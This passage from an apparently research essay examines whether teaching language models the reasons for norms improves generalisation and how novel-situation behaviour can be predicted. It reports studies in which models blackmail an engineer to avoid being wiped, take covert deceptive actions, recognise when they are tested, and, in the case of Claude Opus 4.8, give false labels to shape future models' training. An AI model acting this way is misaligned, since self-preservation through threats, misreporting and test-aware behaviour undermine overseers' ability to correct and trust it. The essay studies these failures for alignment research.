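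When several explanations fit the examples, a model seems to favour the one that is easiest to learn given what it already represents. *Follow the Gradient* cites work arguing that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaviour confined to one task, and fits the training data better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) varied how the model learned but found no strong alternative that fitted the data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This preference could explain both patterns. "Be malicious" may be easier to learn than "give bad advice, but only about medicine", just as "this user likes frequent updates" may be easier to infer than "this user puts avoiding harm above correcting mistakes". No experiment has tested this comparison directly, and the two lines of research differ in whether they change the model's parameters.

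A description of the values may not show what a model will learn easily. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted the effect (rank correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when applying them predicted it much better (up to 0.45).

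The part of the network that developers train also matters. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. Let p be the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the rate on another subject. The results lay close to a line,

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

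where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. The slope β describes how strongly changes on the training subject carry over. Training for longer or with a different penalty on large parameters mostly moved models along the same line, so it limited the spread only by weakening what they learned on the training subject.

Training only three layers of the network could change the slope. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Suppose that in both cases 50% of medical answers and 16% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe. If more training raises the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate should rise to about 36% with the steeper slope, but only 26% with the shallower one. Excessive flattery,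 however, spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that when training changes a default character shared across contexts, the change spreads widely, while changes to a character specific to one context tend to stay in that context.

A broad lesson can still be wrong. The rule "withhold if medical" applies to as many requests as the right rule does. Training on confidentiality could also affect how an assistant behaves when no secrets are involved. If refusals are often rewarded, the assistant might learn to respect people's control over their information or to protect itself. Askell and colleagues feared that an assistant that always recommends professional help would learn to protect itself. Both lessons would generalise broadly, but only respect for people's control over their information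 would lead the assistant to share a secret once the user had agreed.

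## Whether teaching reasons makes norms carry over to new situations

A developer who trains a model only on examples has to hope that it generalises from them correctly. The developer could also teach it the reasons behind them. In the confidentiality example, the reason could be that users should control who learns their secrets, unless someone's safety is at stake. That one sentence could settle what the four training cases leave open. The model would need no further examples if it connected the sentence with its verdicts, but only learning to repeat it would not help.

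### Reasons in the constitution and the Model Spec

Askell and colleagues compare guiding a model with clear rules and relying on its judgement. Clear rules make its behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot and manipulation harder, but a rule can lead to bad results in a case its writers didn't foresee. They therefore mostly prefer judgement, and want Claude to understand the relevant considerations well enough to write the rules itself. They keep a few absolute prohibitions but explain those too, because they expect rules that a model understands to generalise better than unexplained constraints.

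OpenAI gives reasons a smaller role. Its Model Spec begins with the company's goals, such as preventing serious harm, and explains how OpenAI balances them. The model should follow the Spec and its instructions, using the goals to interpret anything ambiguous but not pursuing them on its own initiative. OpenAI included some of the more specific rules because models might not reliably derive the right behaviour from general principles, though it thinks this is becoming less of a problem. It also points out that intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade values off against each other.

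### Anthropic's experiments on blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching reasons helps in practice. It used invented scenarios in which models from several companies had sometimes done serious harm. In one, an AI system reading a company's emails learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments on example conversations used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. It misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

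Ignorance doesn't fully explain this behaviour, because models that chose blackmail often recognised it as blackmail in their reasoning, then argued that their goal was too important to let anyone shut them down.

The researchers first trained the model on examples of correct behaviour. They had Claude generate scenarios much like the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

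The researchers then generated new replies with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned only from the replies, which contained much more discussion of ethics than the earlier ones. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the training data to about 85 million tokens.

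All of these transcripts closely resembled the test, so the model might have learned only how to handle this kind of trap. In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why other people need to be part of the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment.

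This result is the strongest support for teaching reasons. Advising an engineer and resisting the temptation to blackmail someone require very different outputs, but some of the same considerations apply to both, such as honesty and respect for human oversight. On Hills's account, someone who understands must be able to handle similar cases, and these cases are similar only in the reasons that apply to them.

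To produce the advice, Claude drafted a user's question, improved it, answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. When the researchers skipped improving the questions, the misconduct rate was 2% instead of about 1%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

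In separate experiments, the researchers trained a model on documents before it learned to hold conversations. Some were invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Others were stories about AI characters who behave well, in which the narrator describes how they reach their decisions. The stories did not focus on blackmail, but training on a large set of both kinds of document cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, since they measure only blackmail and come from a model with much less post-training. In another experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

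### Other explanations of the results

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, not just see it demonstrated. Their results are consistent with this, but other things changed along with the reasons.

The replies may also have been better in ways other than giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues print parts of two transcripts, one written with the extra instruction and one without. The assistant refuses to do wrong in both, and even without the instruction it explains that sabotage would compromise its integrity. With the instruction, it discusses its obligations at greater length, but it also proposes documenting the problem and raising it through proper channels. Training on such transcripts therefore exposes a model to a better course of action as well as better reasons. The rewriting experiment has the same difficulty. Before the final rewrite,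 the answers were already meant to follow the constitution and presumably gave reasons too, yet training on them achieved very little. So the rewriting added something important, but it may have been better judgement, a different tone or more practical suggestions.

Training may also have changed the model's picture of the assistant's character. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated the scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and continued them as science fiction often does. In a version of the sabotage scenario, the model behaved much better when the AI system was named Claude than when it had another name. Stories about admirable AI systems might help by changing what the model expects of AI characters, and Kutasov and colleagues say that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might be enough. This explanation is compatible with learning reasons, because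 a good character acts on good reasons. But a model could also learn to play someone conscientious without learning why any particular norm matters, and it would then have to guess when being conscientious isn't enough to know what to do.

More varied data also helps. The researchers took ordinary training conversations, left the users' requests unchanged, and added more elaborate instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. The model then improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios. The effect was small, but the additions contained no ethical reasoning. Variety could help explain why advice to users worked so well, but it explains the rewriting result poorly, because the situations were the same with and without the final stage.

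### A control for the reasons

To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers could change only the reasons and keep the situations, verdicts and writing quality the same. For the confidentiality norm, they could train three models on the same four cases with explanations of equal length. The first model's explanations would cite consent, the second's the medical topic, and the third's something irrelevant, such as how the assistant formats its replies.

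The explanations can be tested with a case where the user has agreed to let a medical secret be shared and nobody is in danger. If models learn from the reasons, the first model should pass the secret on and the second should withhold it. If careful writing or the impression of a thoughtful character is what matters, all three should behave alike.

If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, the second model might also do badly because training it to assert what it represents as false had taught it to be insincere. A milder control would shuffle the explanations, so that each is sound and well written but accompanies the verdict on a different case. The model would still see the same moral vocabulary and the same thoughtful character.

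A fourth model could learn only what confidentiality protects, without any mention of danger. If it then passed on a secret to save someone's life, and the model with irrelevant explanations did not, the fourth model would have worked out an exception that was in neither its examples nor its explanations. On Dellsén's account, we would expect this of a learner with a good dependency model.

Kutasov and colleagues describe no such control, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* includes something close to one for training on documents. In this 2026 experiment, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly. The documents also explained why the AI system rejected the alternative. A third model did not go through this stage. The researchers then trained all three on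 mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model that had read about good behaviour did best and the one that had read about bad behaviour did worst. On most tests of conversation, those two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third model. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may help by making the subject more salient, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behave. This could also explain some of the benefit of Anthropic's documents.

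One exception was a test of blackmail, where the documents about good behaviour helped more, as Kutasov and colleagues would predict. OpenAI's documents were also about fictional AI systems, whereas many of Anthropic's described Claude's own values.

### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Models trained on documents about the constitution answered some questions differently when asked "what does Claude think" rather than "what do you think". The difference remained after the researchers added conversations with high-quality answers in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the character of Claude.

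A model can know what Claude is supposed to value without accepting those values, just as a historian can know a duelling code. A test that asks about Claude may measure only this knowledge. Asking the model about "you" is a little more informative, but it still measures only the values the model states.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an earlier method of teaching a model to reason about its norms. Previous methods used a written safety policy only to decide which replies to reward, so the model had to infer the policy from examples. In deliberative alignment, developers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and have a model reason about the request before it replies. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train on the request, the reasoning and the reply. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which a second model that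 can read the policy scores the replies. The trained model can recall the policy without seeing it. When a user sent an encoded request for an untraceable way to pay for a website, OpenAI's o1 decoded it, recalled that the policy forbids helping people evade the police, and refused.

Kutasov and colleagues also deleted their guidance before training, but their example conversations contained only the explanations that the assistant gave the user. Deliberative alignment trains the reasoning that comes before the reply, so it has a better chance of shaping the reason the model acts on. However, o1's reasoning mostly refers to what the policy allows, and someone who refuses because a policy forbids something may understand why it is forbidden no better than the person who trusts the priest.

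OpenAI reported that the method generalised well to unfamiliar safety problems. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe a harder test. The researchers taught two models a short document forbidding covert actions, which it defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They hoped the models would avoid deception for the right reasons instead of learning to hide it better. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. In conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured this differently.

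Part of the improvement may come from the model recognising tests. After training, o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%. This increase is much too small to explain a fall of 12.6 percentage points, unless the model often recognised tests without mentioning it, which is possible. When researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the model's reasoning, covert actions became more common.

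Even a complete success would not have shown that the models knew why deception is wrong, because the document consists mostly of commands. For example, the model must assume that a doubtful action breaks the rules, and it must accept no justification for an exception. Apollo Research also found rare cases in which a model considered the document's rules and broke them anyway, or made up principles that were not in the document. After further training on other skills, o4-mini treated the rules as slightly less binding, and its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

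Smaller models can learn this style of reasoning while keeping some of their old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. The small models learned the reasoning but still gave some harmful answers, often to requests that they answered safely on most other attempts. During harmful answers, their internal activity tended to be closer to that of the model before this training. Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose the safest-looking of eight answers, which cut the success rate of attacks by about 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. The models' remaining harmful behaviour is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' view that a model falls back on what it learned earlier when its safety training doesn't cover a situation.

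### How easily examples override reasons

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to teaching norms through documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can follow a charter, which shares work among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favour the same crew.

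As in the confidentiality case, these examples fit two rules, and which one the model learned depended on the documents. When the rules later called for different choices, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. A version trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the dispatcher violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

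The model may have made a reasonable inference, even though its grasp of the charter looks fragile. The profit rule, choosing the cheapest crew, fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them. Suppose each of the 164 conflicting examples raised the odds of the profit rule over the charter by just 10%. Together they would multiply those odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. A neural network doesn't calculate such odds, but consistent examples can easily outweigh general statements in documents. Developers who explain a norm to a model therefore still have to look for examples that contradict it.

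Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the examples never demonstrated. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed those clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second experiment using an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after they were trained on examples of the other rules.

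These experiments test memory of rules more than understanding of reasons. One clause of the charter settles ties by a crew's position in a register, and a rule of the invented language requires two semicolons at the end of every line. Nobody could derive either from a deeper purpose. A better test of understanding would leave out a rule that the system could derive from a purpose the documents explain.

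When the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, one model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. The model had memorised the charter, and reading it affected the model's reasoning, but the charter did not determine its choice.

A team at Google DeepMind had better results in 2026 with Gemini 3 Flash. They trained it on documents describing good traits and the reasons behind particular actions, and on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits. They tested it in very different situations, such as acting as a therapist to someone with delusions, or working as an agent under pressure to break rules. The conversations improved behaviour on all four tests, and the documents did so on most. In early attempts, however, models could list the traits long before they reliably showed them.

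The team also saw reasonable examples teach the model a surface feature. They wanted it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote conversations in which it did. The model began to ask for clarification even when someone asked "What is 1+1?", because too few of the examples showed a clear request that needed no clarification. The document that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against one another and when not to follow them, but the team did not test the effect of this explanation separately.

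### When reasons and rules conflict

A model that has learned the reasons for its norms may also break a rule when those reasons seem to count against following it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), models had to label transcripts according to whether an AI assistant had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the assistant had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant".

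Claude Opus 4.8 falsely labelled an assistant's refusals "compliant" 74.4% of the time when the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with the true label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The rate was only 3.3% when the prompt said that developers would instead use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose. In some of their reasoning, Claude models acknowledged that the assistant had refused and explained that the true label would teach future models to obey harmful orders.

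Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the percentages don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use. There is also no evidence that teaching reasons caused them, although Anthropic has used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on its main models since Claude Opus 4.5. Concern about surveillance still seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar task, but honesty often did not.

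The constitution allows Claude to decline a task it objects to, and asks it not to influence the training of models without permission. When the researchers added "decline to label" as an option, Claude models mostly chose it, but Opus 4.8 still gave the false label in 16.7% of cases. How developers will use a label can be a reason to refuse to give one, but it doesn't affect whether the assistant followed its instructions.

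## Whether a measure of understanding can predict behaviour in novel situations

Developers want to find failures such as Claude Opus 4.8's false labels before they release a model. They can measure how well a model understands its norms in familiar situations, but they can't test it in situations nobody has thought of. The measure would be useful if models with higher scores also behaved better in unfamiliar situations.

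### What a predictive test needs

A score can predict a learner's behaviour only in cases that weren't used to calculate it. Suppose a tester gives several learners all 32 single-feature changes in the confidentiality example, and finds that those with higher scores also get more of the dangerous cases right. This isn't a prediction, because the scores already depend partly on the learners' answers in the dangerous cases. Of the 32 changes, 20 involve at least one such case.

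To avoid this circularity, the tester should score understanding in familiar situations and measure behaviour in different ones. The tester also needs to choose the new situations before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick, even unintentionally, situations in which the score happens to predict behaviour.

Testing whether a measure of understanding predicts behaviour takes more than two models, because any two differ in many ways besides their understanding. By a standard formula, a tester needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the measure and behaviour, and about 85 if the correlation is 0.3. A tester who relies on variants of one model needs more, because the variants resemble each other.

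Finally, the measure has to improve on ordinary test accuracy. Capable models tend to do well on most tests, so almost any score will correlate with good conduct. Let A be a model's accuracy on ordinary familiar cases, U its score for understanding, and N its rate of good conduct on the new ground. The tester fits

N = a + bA + cU + error

to some of the models, fits it again without the term cU, and uses both versions to predict N for the remaining models. The measure adds something only if the version with U makes better predictions.

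In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before checking how often the released model misbehaved. Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

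For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, they predicted the direction of such changes correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, for the kinds of misbehaviour that both covered.

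### Predicting the dangerous cases

Williams and colleagues' method predicts behaviour in the kinds of conversation people already have. The confidentiality example shows why it is harder to predict behaviour in a new kind of situation. We can score learners on the eight cases without danger, then test them on the eight with danger. Among the cases without danger, twelve pairs differ in only one feature. Four of these pairs differ in consent, which is relevant, and the other eight differ in topic or wording, which are not.

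| Learner | Verdicts without danger (of 8) | Relevant changes (of 4) | Irrelevant changes (of 8) | Verdicts with danger (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold if medical | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Always pass on | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Pass on only with consent | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Stored table, otherwise pass on | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Right rule | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The consent rule and the right rule both score perfectly on the familiar cases, but the consent rule is right in only 4 of the 8 dangerous cases, no better than the medical rule. Across the five learners, the correlation between scores on relevant changes and scores on the dangerous cases is exactly zero. We chose the learners by hand, so this result is not evidence about real models, but it shows that competence with known features may not carry over to a new one. An internal test that uses only the familiar cases has the same limit, because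 swapping the internal state that represents consent would change the verdict in both learners.

Two learners with no grasp of confidentiality score perfectly in the last column, because passing the information on is the right choice in every case there. The novel situations should therefore include some where a new feature favours withholding, such as an address that would lead a violent man to his former partner. If the user has agreed to share the address, even the right rule fails, because it was right only about four features.

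Knowing why consent matters might help in both kinds of case. A tester could ask, without mentioning danger, whether it is fine to share the secrets of a user who will never find out, or whether consent counts if the user was joking. A learner whose answers depend on people's interests has a way to work out that danger matters too. But a learner could know why consent matters and still follow the consent rule, because it thinks people's control over their information outweighs any danger. So the tester also needs to ask how the learner weighs one interest against another, perhaps using other norms, such as whether to break a promise in order to help an injured stranger.

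### Holding out a whole requirement

Leaving all cases involving danger out of training is different from leaving out cases at random, because the learner then has nothing from which to learn one of the requirements. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a theory of alignment on this difference. It proposes describing what people want as a large collection of specific requirements, training on some of them and testing on others.

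Each requirement has its own cases, a measure of loss between 0 and 1, and a threshold for how much loss is acceptable. If a system's average loss exceeds the threshold, its violation is the square of the excess, and otherwise the violation is zero. The quantity of interest is

gap = average violation over all requirements − average violation over the training requirements.

A large gap means that success in training gives too favourable a picture. To estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

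8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

fresh requirements and test about 1/ε cases of each, along with the same number of cases from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with ten cases each.

This is a guarantee for the worst case, and fewer requirements may be enough in practice. But an error of 0.1 is large on this scale. If no requirement allowed any failures, a system that broke each one 32% of the time would have an average violation of only about 0.1. A developer seems unlikely to write thousands of separate requirements for an assistant's conduct, so a measure of understanding that could predict conduct from far fewer would be very useful.

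The guarantee also assumes that the tester draws the fresh requirements at random from the whole collection. If the collection contains no requirement that covers a particular danger, drawing more requirements from it won't test for that danger. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture people's intentions.

### When ordinary accuracy is enough

Image classifiers have shown a similar problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters. The 50 versions averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A version's accuracy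 on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in other situations. They found this in BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 versions to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. In a second test, the sentences made the answer clear without assumptions about gender, but the versions still relied to different degrees on stereotypes about occupations. Across the versions, the correlation between gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

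A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in a much larger collection of models. For *Accuracy on the Line*, they trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. When they converted the accuracies to positions on the normal curve, as Mukherjee and colleagues later did for unsafe advice, the results in many comparisons lay almost exactly on a line. For 219 models tested on a newly collected set of photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The models did worse on the new photographs, but by a predictable amount, so a measure of understanding would have added almost nothing to the prediction.

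This didn't hold for every kind of change. Models that classified familiar tissue samples for tumours with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a hospital that was not in their training data.

The range of models in each study helps reconcile the two. A line can fit very well across models that range from poor to excellent, even if models with the same accuracy on familiar data differ on new data. D'Amour and colleagues compared only models that performed almost equally on familiar data. A developer choosing between two good assistants is usually in the same position, since both will probably pass the ordinary tests.

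Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which the line appears if the change in the data is unrelated to the classifiers being tested. The line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses a change that will lower their accuracy. People regularly try to make AI assistants fail, so ordinary accuracy is probably a poorer guide to how an assistant will behave in new situations than it is for a classifier of holiday photographs.

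### Recalling the constitution and behaving well

The closest thing to a direct test is a set of experiments in which Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues trained many variants on different mixtures of these documents. They measured how well each variant recalled facts about the constitution, how well it answered open-ended questions about its values, and how often it blackmailed. Variants that recalled more also gave better answers and blackmailed less. The constitution doesn't discuss the blackmail scenario, so the experiments measured behaviour in a novel situation.

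Kutasov and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution and not just memorised it. But recall is itself a test of memory. The variants also trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve both recall and conduct without either affecting the other. Comparing variants with the same amount of training would help separate these explanations.

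Other results in the study suggest that the correlation depends on how the models learned. When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, models recalled less, but their open-ended answers were only slightly worse. Later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended answers. Recall may therefore predict conduct among models trained in similar ways but mislead a tester who compares models trained differently.

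The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shows more clearly that a test score can fail to predict behaviour in novel situations. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods, scored zero. Although the two models scored about the same on this test, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

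The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training scenarios were responsible. The controlled experiments support that explanation, though. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate audits.

### Forecasting the effects of training

Several recent studies try to predict how training will generalise, though none uses a measure of how well a model understands a norm. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* describes an experiment that trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how the other traits changed. The best predictor of these changes was the effect of the same training on the other two models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35, and the models' forecasts about themselves reached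 0.24.

A much simpler forecast did better than either. Models tended to drift in a characteristic direction whatever trait the researchers trained, and assuming that this would happen again gave a correlation of 0.58. Some effects were also hard to guess from a trait's description. For example, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Trying the training on other models first helps when a developer knows what to measure, but not with a situation that nobody has tested on any model.

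Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, came close to meeting the requirements for a predictive test. They forecast whether training a model on a particular dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, and tested their forecasts on stronger models and different datasets from those used to develop the method. An AI agent read each dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined these ratings with the usual rate of such increases and the AI model's behaviour before training.

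Given one case where misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, this method assigned the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading models that only read examples from the dataset did so 48% to 65% of the time (chance is 50%). But Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, though the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

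Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can also help predict its behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the values in each set were. After training, they inserted a reply that violated the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on sets with more similar representations were more likely to return, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' written descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. The internal measure reflects how well a set of values fits together inside a model, which is at least closer to understanding than a count of correct verdicts.

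### Models that recognise tests

If a model recognises both the test of understanding and the test of conduct, it may do well on both for that reason alone. A correlation between the two would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. This is a serious problem because most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

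Testing models on real conversations largely solves this. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real conversations, three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in actual use. Agents are harder to test because they also use tools, such as access to a company's files, that a tester can't safely expose to an unreleased model. Another model therefore imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitator was given the original transcript, the code and other information.

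Existing conversations contain few new situations, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. A tester could add an unfamiliar feature, such as danger, to real conversations, then check that models are no more likely to classify the edited versions as tests than they are the originals.

### Training on the measure

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what can happen when developers train on a test. Even if they never train on it directly, they may keep changing the training until the score improves. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of safety training can fit a model to the tests that revealed its faults, or teach it to hide those faults.

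The obvious remedy is to keep the new cases secret, ideally by having an outside organisation hold them, and to replace them after use. The tester could also measure how quickly the score loses its predictive value by training some variants of the model on near-copies of the test. If their scores rise but their behaviour in novel situations doesn't improve, the measure is only safe to use on models whose developers haven't trained them on similar tests.

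### Norms without an agreed answer

The more unfamiliar a situation is, the less likely people are to agree about what a model should do in it. Testers can instead ask people which features of the situation matter. People may disagree about how much danger justifies revealing a secret, but still agree that danger counts in favour of revealing it and that formal wording doesn't. Testers can then check, as Libert and colleagues did with rising stakes, whether a model becomes more willing to reveal the secret as the danger grows.

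Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the materials for their benchmark in a similar way, by asking people whether each candidate item was a deep value or a shallow preference. Excluding neutral ratings, people agreed with the intended classification 70% of the time overall and 90% of the time for the items the researchers selected. Agreement about features won't settle every case, and for the rest a tester could invent a norm whose stated purpose determines the right answer.

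### Measuring how new a situation is

A tester who finds that a score predicts behaviour in slightly unfamiliar situations will want to know whether it still does so in less familiar ones. The tester could measure how unfamiliar a question is by how far the original model's internal activity on it differs from its activity on the training data. Li and colleagues used this distance to help predict how far misbehaviour would spread.

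However, the distance scale may partly measure how open a question is, because in three of the four datasets, questions that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to the training data. Distance also failed to predict how misbehaviour changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random text. A direction fitted to the trained models' behaviour did better, but a tester can't calculate it before seeing some of that behaviour.

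Even a perfect measure of distance would not show whether the right verdict should change. Adding one sentence about a patient's dangerous allergy barely alters a long conversation but can reverse the right verdict, while translating the whole conversation into Polish alters every word and should leave the verdict the same. Until there is a better scale, testers could record the distance and report separate results for new wording, new combinations of known features, new relevant features and new kinds of task.

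### A protocol

These remedies can be combined in one experiment:

1. **Choose the norms and the new ground.** Take several norms, such as confidentiality, keeping promises and sharing out work fairly. For each, pick a relevant feature to leave out of post-training. For confidentiality, this could be danger. Write cases that contain the feature, including some where it favours disclosure and some where it counts against it. Have people confirm that it matters, then seal the cases.

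2. **Train about 40 variants.** Start from four different models and train each in ten ways. Some variants should learn from verdicts alone, some from verdicts with reasons and some from documents. Others should train on near-copies of the tests in the next step. Vary the amount of training separately from the method. Pre-trained models will already know something about danger, so include one invented norm whose relevant features they can't have read about.

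3. **Score the variants on familiar cases only.** Record ordinary accuracy first. Then change one feature at a time and score relevant and irrelevant changes separately. Next, ask about the reasons behind the norm without mentioning the missing feature.

4. **Test the variants internally.** Swap the state for consent between matching cases and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Then look for a state that represents harm to people, and check whether strengthening it makes the model more reluctant to reveal a harmful secret. If this state already affects familiar verdicts, danger has a way to affect new ones.

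5. **Fix the forecasts.** Use the variants of three models to predict the conduct of the fourth, and repeat this so that each model is left out once. Make one forecast from ordinary accuracy and the amount of training. Make others by adding the changed-feature scores, the answers about reasons and the internal results, first one at a time and then together.

6. **Open the sealed cases and measure conduct.** Put them into edited versions of real conversations, and into tasks where the model needs the secret to finish its work. Check how often the models recognise a test.

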